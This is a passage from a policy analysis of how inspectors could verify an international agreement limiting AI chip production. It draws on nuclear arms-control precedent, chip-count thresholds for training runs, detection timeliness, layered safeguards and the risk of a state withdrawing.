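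States raised similar fears about nuclear inspections. Baker describes precautions such as searching inspectors' equipment, escorting them throughout a visit, and using cameras that do not transmit live pictures. He also quotes an IAEA report that the agency has had no substantiated case of an unauthorised disclosure since 1970. This record is encouraging, but a successful spy might leave no evidence, and IAEA inspectors work for an international agency rather than a plant's main competitor.

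The host state might also fear that inspections would help an enemy choose targets. American strikes severely damaged Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in June 2025, and inspectors have had no access since, according to NucNet. The IAEA (2025) reported that, as of 3 September 2025, Iran had sent no accounting reports for any nuclear facility under safeguards since the attacks. A host state could cite this case even without evidence that inspectors' information had guided the strikes.

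Satellites can already locate large fabs, and Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Floor plans are more dangerous to share than locations, because they could show which substation or gas supply to hit to stop the whole plant. The plans should stay at the fab under both sides' seals, and inspectors should not take copies home.

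### Who would inspect TSMC, Samsung and Intel?

A host state would probably reject an agreement that opened only its own fabs to inspection. Countries without nuclear weapons raised a similar objection when negotiating nuclear inspections, fearing that the burden would put their industries at a disadvantage. Baker reports that the nuclear-armed states' offer to accept inspections of their own commercial plants was critical in easing this concern. Those states wanted protection too, and a protocol published by the UK government (2018) restates the IAEA's duty to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets.

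For AI chips, the equivalent offer would be to open Intel's, Samsung's and TSMC's fabs to inspectors. The United States could offer access to Intel's American fabs, but South Korea would have to agree to inspections of Samsung's South Korean fabs. TSMC's main fabs are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so even the wording of an invitation to Chinese inspectors could cause a dispute.

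These companies could reasonably object that equal access would put them at greater risk. Their processes are more advanced than SMIC's, so a Chinese engineer would have more to learn at TSMC than a Taiwanese engineer would at SMIC. Much of the sensitive information at SMIC concerns its yield and the origin of its machines, which would interest foreign governments more than it would interest leading chipmakers. Baker notes that states in the nuclear negotiations also seemed most worried about inspections of the industrial steps where they led.

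Using inspectors from third countries would reduce the risk to process secrets. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site describes a rule barring citizens of either the inspected state or the state that requested the inspection from the team. Suitable inspectors would be harder to find for chips, because many engineers with advanced fab experience work in China, Taiwan, the United States or American allies. Singapore and Malaysia have experienced chip engineers, but some would need training on the newest machines, and many work for companies with a stake in the result.

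The two sides could also agree to inspect only the gates, packaging plants and key stations in both countries, and to enter the clean rooms only when they have a specific suspicion. TSMC, Samsung and Intel would then reveal much less about their processes. But inspectors would lose the permanent cameras at SMIC's scanners, which give them their best chance of catching a swapped mask.

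## How soon would the combined checks expose cheating?

Without cameras at SMIC's scanners, inspectors might still find a swapped mask by taking finished chips apart, but only months later, when other chips made with the same mask could already be in use. Nuclear inspectors plan for such delays by setting a timeliness goal, which is how soon they should notice that a significant quantity of material is missing. A significant quantity is roughly the amount a state needs for one nuclear explosive, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA's timeliness goal is one month for separated plutonium, but three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, because a state would need longer to make a weapon from those materials.

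No treaty sets such quantities for AI chips. The closest equivalents would be the number of chips needed for a large training run and the time before that run could begin.

### How many chips matter

The number of chips a training run needs is:

chips = C ÷ (s × u × t)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, s is the chip's peak speed in operations per second, u is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds.

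Huawei's fastest Ascend 910Bs perform about 400 trillion operations a second, so 800 trillion is a reasonable estimate of the peak speed of the two-die 910C. If each 910C averages 35 percent of that, it can perform about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, or 8.8 × 10²¹ in a year.

The table applies these assumptions to runs of four sizes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban any run larger than the smallest of the four.

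| Operations in the run | For comparison | 910Cs needed for 90 days | 910Cs needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Limit in the MIRI draft | 460 | 110 |
| 10²⁵ | Level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk | 4,600 | 1,100 |
| 10²⁶ | Reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked | 46,000 | 11,000 |
| 10²⁷ | Ten times that threshold | 460,000 | 110,000 |

Developers rarely publish the size of their largest runs, but outside estimates put some above 10²⁶ operations by 2025. In 2023 Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. On 910Cs, that would be about 9 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁶ operations. The lower figure, 10,000 chips, is a reasonable starting point for defining a significant quantity.

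A data centre with 10,000 910Cs, which have about the same peak speed as 8,000 H100s, is close to the smallest that intelligence agencies could expect to find. According to the MIRI draft, sites with more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips are hard to hide. Agencies could probably also find sites with around 10,000, but it is uncertain whether they could find sites with 1,000.

The threshold would have to fall over time. According to an estimate in the same draft, better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given AI capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, 3,300 chips could do the work of 10,000 after one year, and 1,100 after two. An agreement with the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations would need a threshold of a few hundred chips from the start. At the yields in the earlier example, the dies for 460 chips would come from 48 wafers, which fit in two carriers.

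Inspectors should also apply the threshold to a running total. A state that hid 800 chips a month would pass 10,000 in just over a year, although no single month's loss would look serious.

### How long inspectors would have

The time available to expose cheating before training begins depends on what the state diverts. JP Morgan estimated that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package. If the last two of those months come after the wafer leaves the fab, and installing the chips in a data centre takes another month, training could begin nine months after an undeclared wafer start, three months after the theft of a finished wafer, or one month after the theft of a finished chip.

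Inspectors would need to notice cheating well before then. Podvig and Woolf explain that American and Soviet negotiators wanted to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond to them. For chips, the MIRI draft would first give an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's executive council then called a challenge inspection, the state would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the council could call one only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

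Detection goals of six months for undeclared wafer starts, two months for finished wafers and two weeks for finished chips would leave some time for this.

Daily checks could meet all three goals. If 10,000 finished chips disappeared at once, the shift-by-shift comparison of packages against key certificates would show the gap the same day. The fab in the earlier example makes that many in less than two days.

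Missing wafers would take longer to detect. A camera at the first machine records each wafer's number, but inspectors would not notice a theft until the wafer failed to arrive at the probe tester, perhaps six months later. Random stock checks could reveal the loss sooner. If 1,040 of the 160,000 wafers in production were missing, enough for 10,000 chips, inspectors who asked to see about 350 wafers at random would have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the missing ones.

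Some of the monthly checks would be too slow. Under the example rule for chips in use, an owner has a week to produce a chip after it misses two monthly reports. A chip that disappeared the day after reporting could be gone for more than two months before its owner had to produce it. Weekly reports would cut this to about three weeks. Monthly visits to four of a fab's 40 closed areas would have only a 27 percent chance of finding a hidden scanner within three months.

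An annual comparison with a memory supplier's sales would be slower still. If a state already had the dies and bought extra memory in January, its secret data centre could be training models by the summer, months before anyone compared the accounts. Comparing them quarterly would be much more useful.

Laboratory examination would take the longest. Photographing every layer of a security module might occupy one microscope for seven months, during which the fab in the example would finish another 1.3 million chips. If the flaw were in the approved design, all of them would have it. More microscopes would shorten the delay, but it would be safer to examine chips from the trial batch and forbid mass production until the laboratory had finished.

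### Five layers of defence

Baker concludes that methods adapted from nuclear arms control would provide at least five layers of defence against large numbers of hidden chips. At least two would cover each way of obtaining such chips, at least two more would cover each way of storing or using them, and human sources would add another. Baker also counts three layers against tampering at declared sites, but one of them, video surveillance, would not reveal a flaw built in at the fab.

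Baker tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable and thinks some layers could detect at least 90 percent of attempted violations. If the layers fail independently and each has a chance p of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one of n layers detects it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for random sampling.

Five layers that each had only a 50 percent chance would together have a 97 percent chance. But suppose four of them relied on the fab's lot log, and the state had a chance s of falsifying it well enough to defeat all four. The combined chance would then be:

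P = (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − p)⁵] + s × p

| Chance that a false log defeats four layers | Chance of detecting the violation |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 97 percent |
| 20 percent | 88 percent |
| 50 percent | 73 percent |
| 100 percent | 50 percent |

Better layers would not remove the problem. If each had a 90 percent chance of catching a violation, five independent layers would miss one in 100,000. If they shared a weakness to false logs, which succeeded 20 percent of the time, they would miss one in 50. A host state would also plan its cheating around the checks it knew about, so it would look for shared weaknesses like this one.

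Some checks could fail together because they rely on the same source. Unless inspectors have their own cameras, the lot log supplies the number of wafer starts, the expected number of exposures for each mask and the entries in the daily mailbox. The probe tester's program determines the reported yield, which dies go to the crusher and how many chips should later receive keys. The inspectors' cameras could also fail together if they all ran the same software and the state found a flaw in it.

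Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers for checking how states use AI chips: security features on the chip, two kinds of external monitoring device, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. But they acknowledge that chips designed to refuse forbidden work would only partly back up the other layers, because someone would first have to find the fabs and perhaps the older data centres. Whistleblowing and interviews could also fail together if a state frightened its engineers into silence.

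Evidence held by different parties is harder to falsify all at once. Inspectors could combine their own cameras with a foreign memory maker's sales records and satellite images from a third country. If each source independently had a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, the three together would detect 88 percent of violations. That is more than the five layers in the table would detect if the state had a 50 percent chance of falsifying the log.

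### The arms-control record

Inspections of declared nuclear sites have a good record. Baker finds no attempt to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from them in about 50 years of comprehensive safeguards. Small amounts reportedly went missing in countries including Yugoslavia and South Korea. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned larger diversions but never carried them out. Iraq dropped its plan after bombing by the American-led coalition accidentally destroyed other equipment it needed for a weapon.

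This record suggests that inspections deter states from cheating at declared sites. It is weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a state that tried, because hardly any did.

The five-year delay before the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty is less reassuring. Baker still tentatively judges American monitoring adequate, because Russia apparently took another two years to finish testing the banned missile. Five years after the accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the number of intermediate-range missiles the Soviet Union had before the treaty.

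A similar delay would be much more serious for AI chips. In five years, a secret data centre could complete five training runs of a year each, and its chips would probably be obsolete by then.

Even prompt detection may not settle a dispute quickly. In the early 1980s the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. When American officials raised the matter in 1983, the Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and it did not admit the violation until 1989. Podvig and Woolf doubt that the radar had much military significance, so the delay probably did little harm.

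Inspections can also stop altogether. The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic, although the IAEA continued its own. Russia later suspended its participation in the treaty during its invasion of Ukraine. Baker notes that Russia did this openly rather than subtly evading inspections. Still, it shows that a single decision can disable every check that depends on access. At the fab in the earlier example, 192,000 chips would go unchecked each month without inspectors. The MIRI draft would sensibly halt AI chip production at any plant where monitoring is not in place.

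### Ready within a year, or still unsolved?

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of inspecting fabs within a year as "High", while Baker and colleagues consider the security problems of on-chip verification severe and unsolved. These judgements mostly concern different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to.

Scher and Thiergart give a rating of "High" when they know of no major technological hurdle, even if some details are finicky. Their time estimates assume that governments respond as strongly as the United States did to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings. Their entry on fab inspection includes checking that plants build in the agreed features, but a separate entry covers the harder work of reviewing designs and matching chips to them.

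Within a year, inspectors could plausibly be counting wafers, dies and packages with cameras and scales. But even with full access from the host state, they would still lack a proven way to show that a chip's circuits were free of hidden flaws. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work makes a similar distinction for data centres. Inspectors could start counting chips there almost immediately, but chips that securely report their own location would need better protection against tampering.

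The hardware problems had attracted little research by early 2025. Baker and colleagues attribute this to the unusual assumption that a chip's designer, manufacturer and user might all work together to deceive an inspector. They cite $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025, which together roughly equal the price of one 7-nanometre mask set.

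An agreement could start with the count while this research continues. Inspectors should rely on the chips' reports about themselves only after laboratories have found deliberate changes in test chips made on SMIC's own process.

### A state that leaves keeps its fabs

A state might also stop hiding its violations and withdraw from the agreement. If the fab in the earlier example kept running, the 160,000 wafers already in production would yield about 1.5 million chips, none of which would need governance features.

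The MIRI draft includes a rule meant to limit this danger in advance. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but the executive council would have to agree by consensus to any transfer of chipmaking equipment, after considering the risk that the buyer would withdraw. According to the notes published by If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, while a state could use chipmaking equipment for many. A state could therefore join the agreement, build up a supply chain and then leave.

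Controls on transfers would limit China less, because it already has many foreign scanners and has begun making its own. The draft would also let the council cap chip production, and a cap could help more. If the cap were 20,000 chips a month, only about 17,000 wafers would be in production at any time, enough for 160,000 chips. A state that withdrew could return to full production, but the first extra chips would take about eight months to finish.

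A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to hand over its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or permanently disable them, under supervision. The draft acknowledges that these requirements go beyond past treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires only 90 days' notice.

A state that was leaving the agreement to make ungoverned chips would want to keep its fabs. According to the draft, other states could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. But it also says that penalties may not be enough, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

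The draft also mentions stronger safeguards that it does not require. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres, or require new chips to have licences that several countries must renew. The licences would work only if the chips enforced them, and a state that had secretly built a way around the licence check could leave the agreement and keep its chips running.
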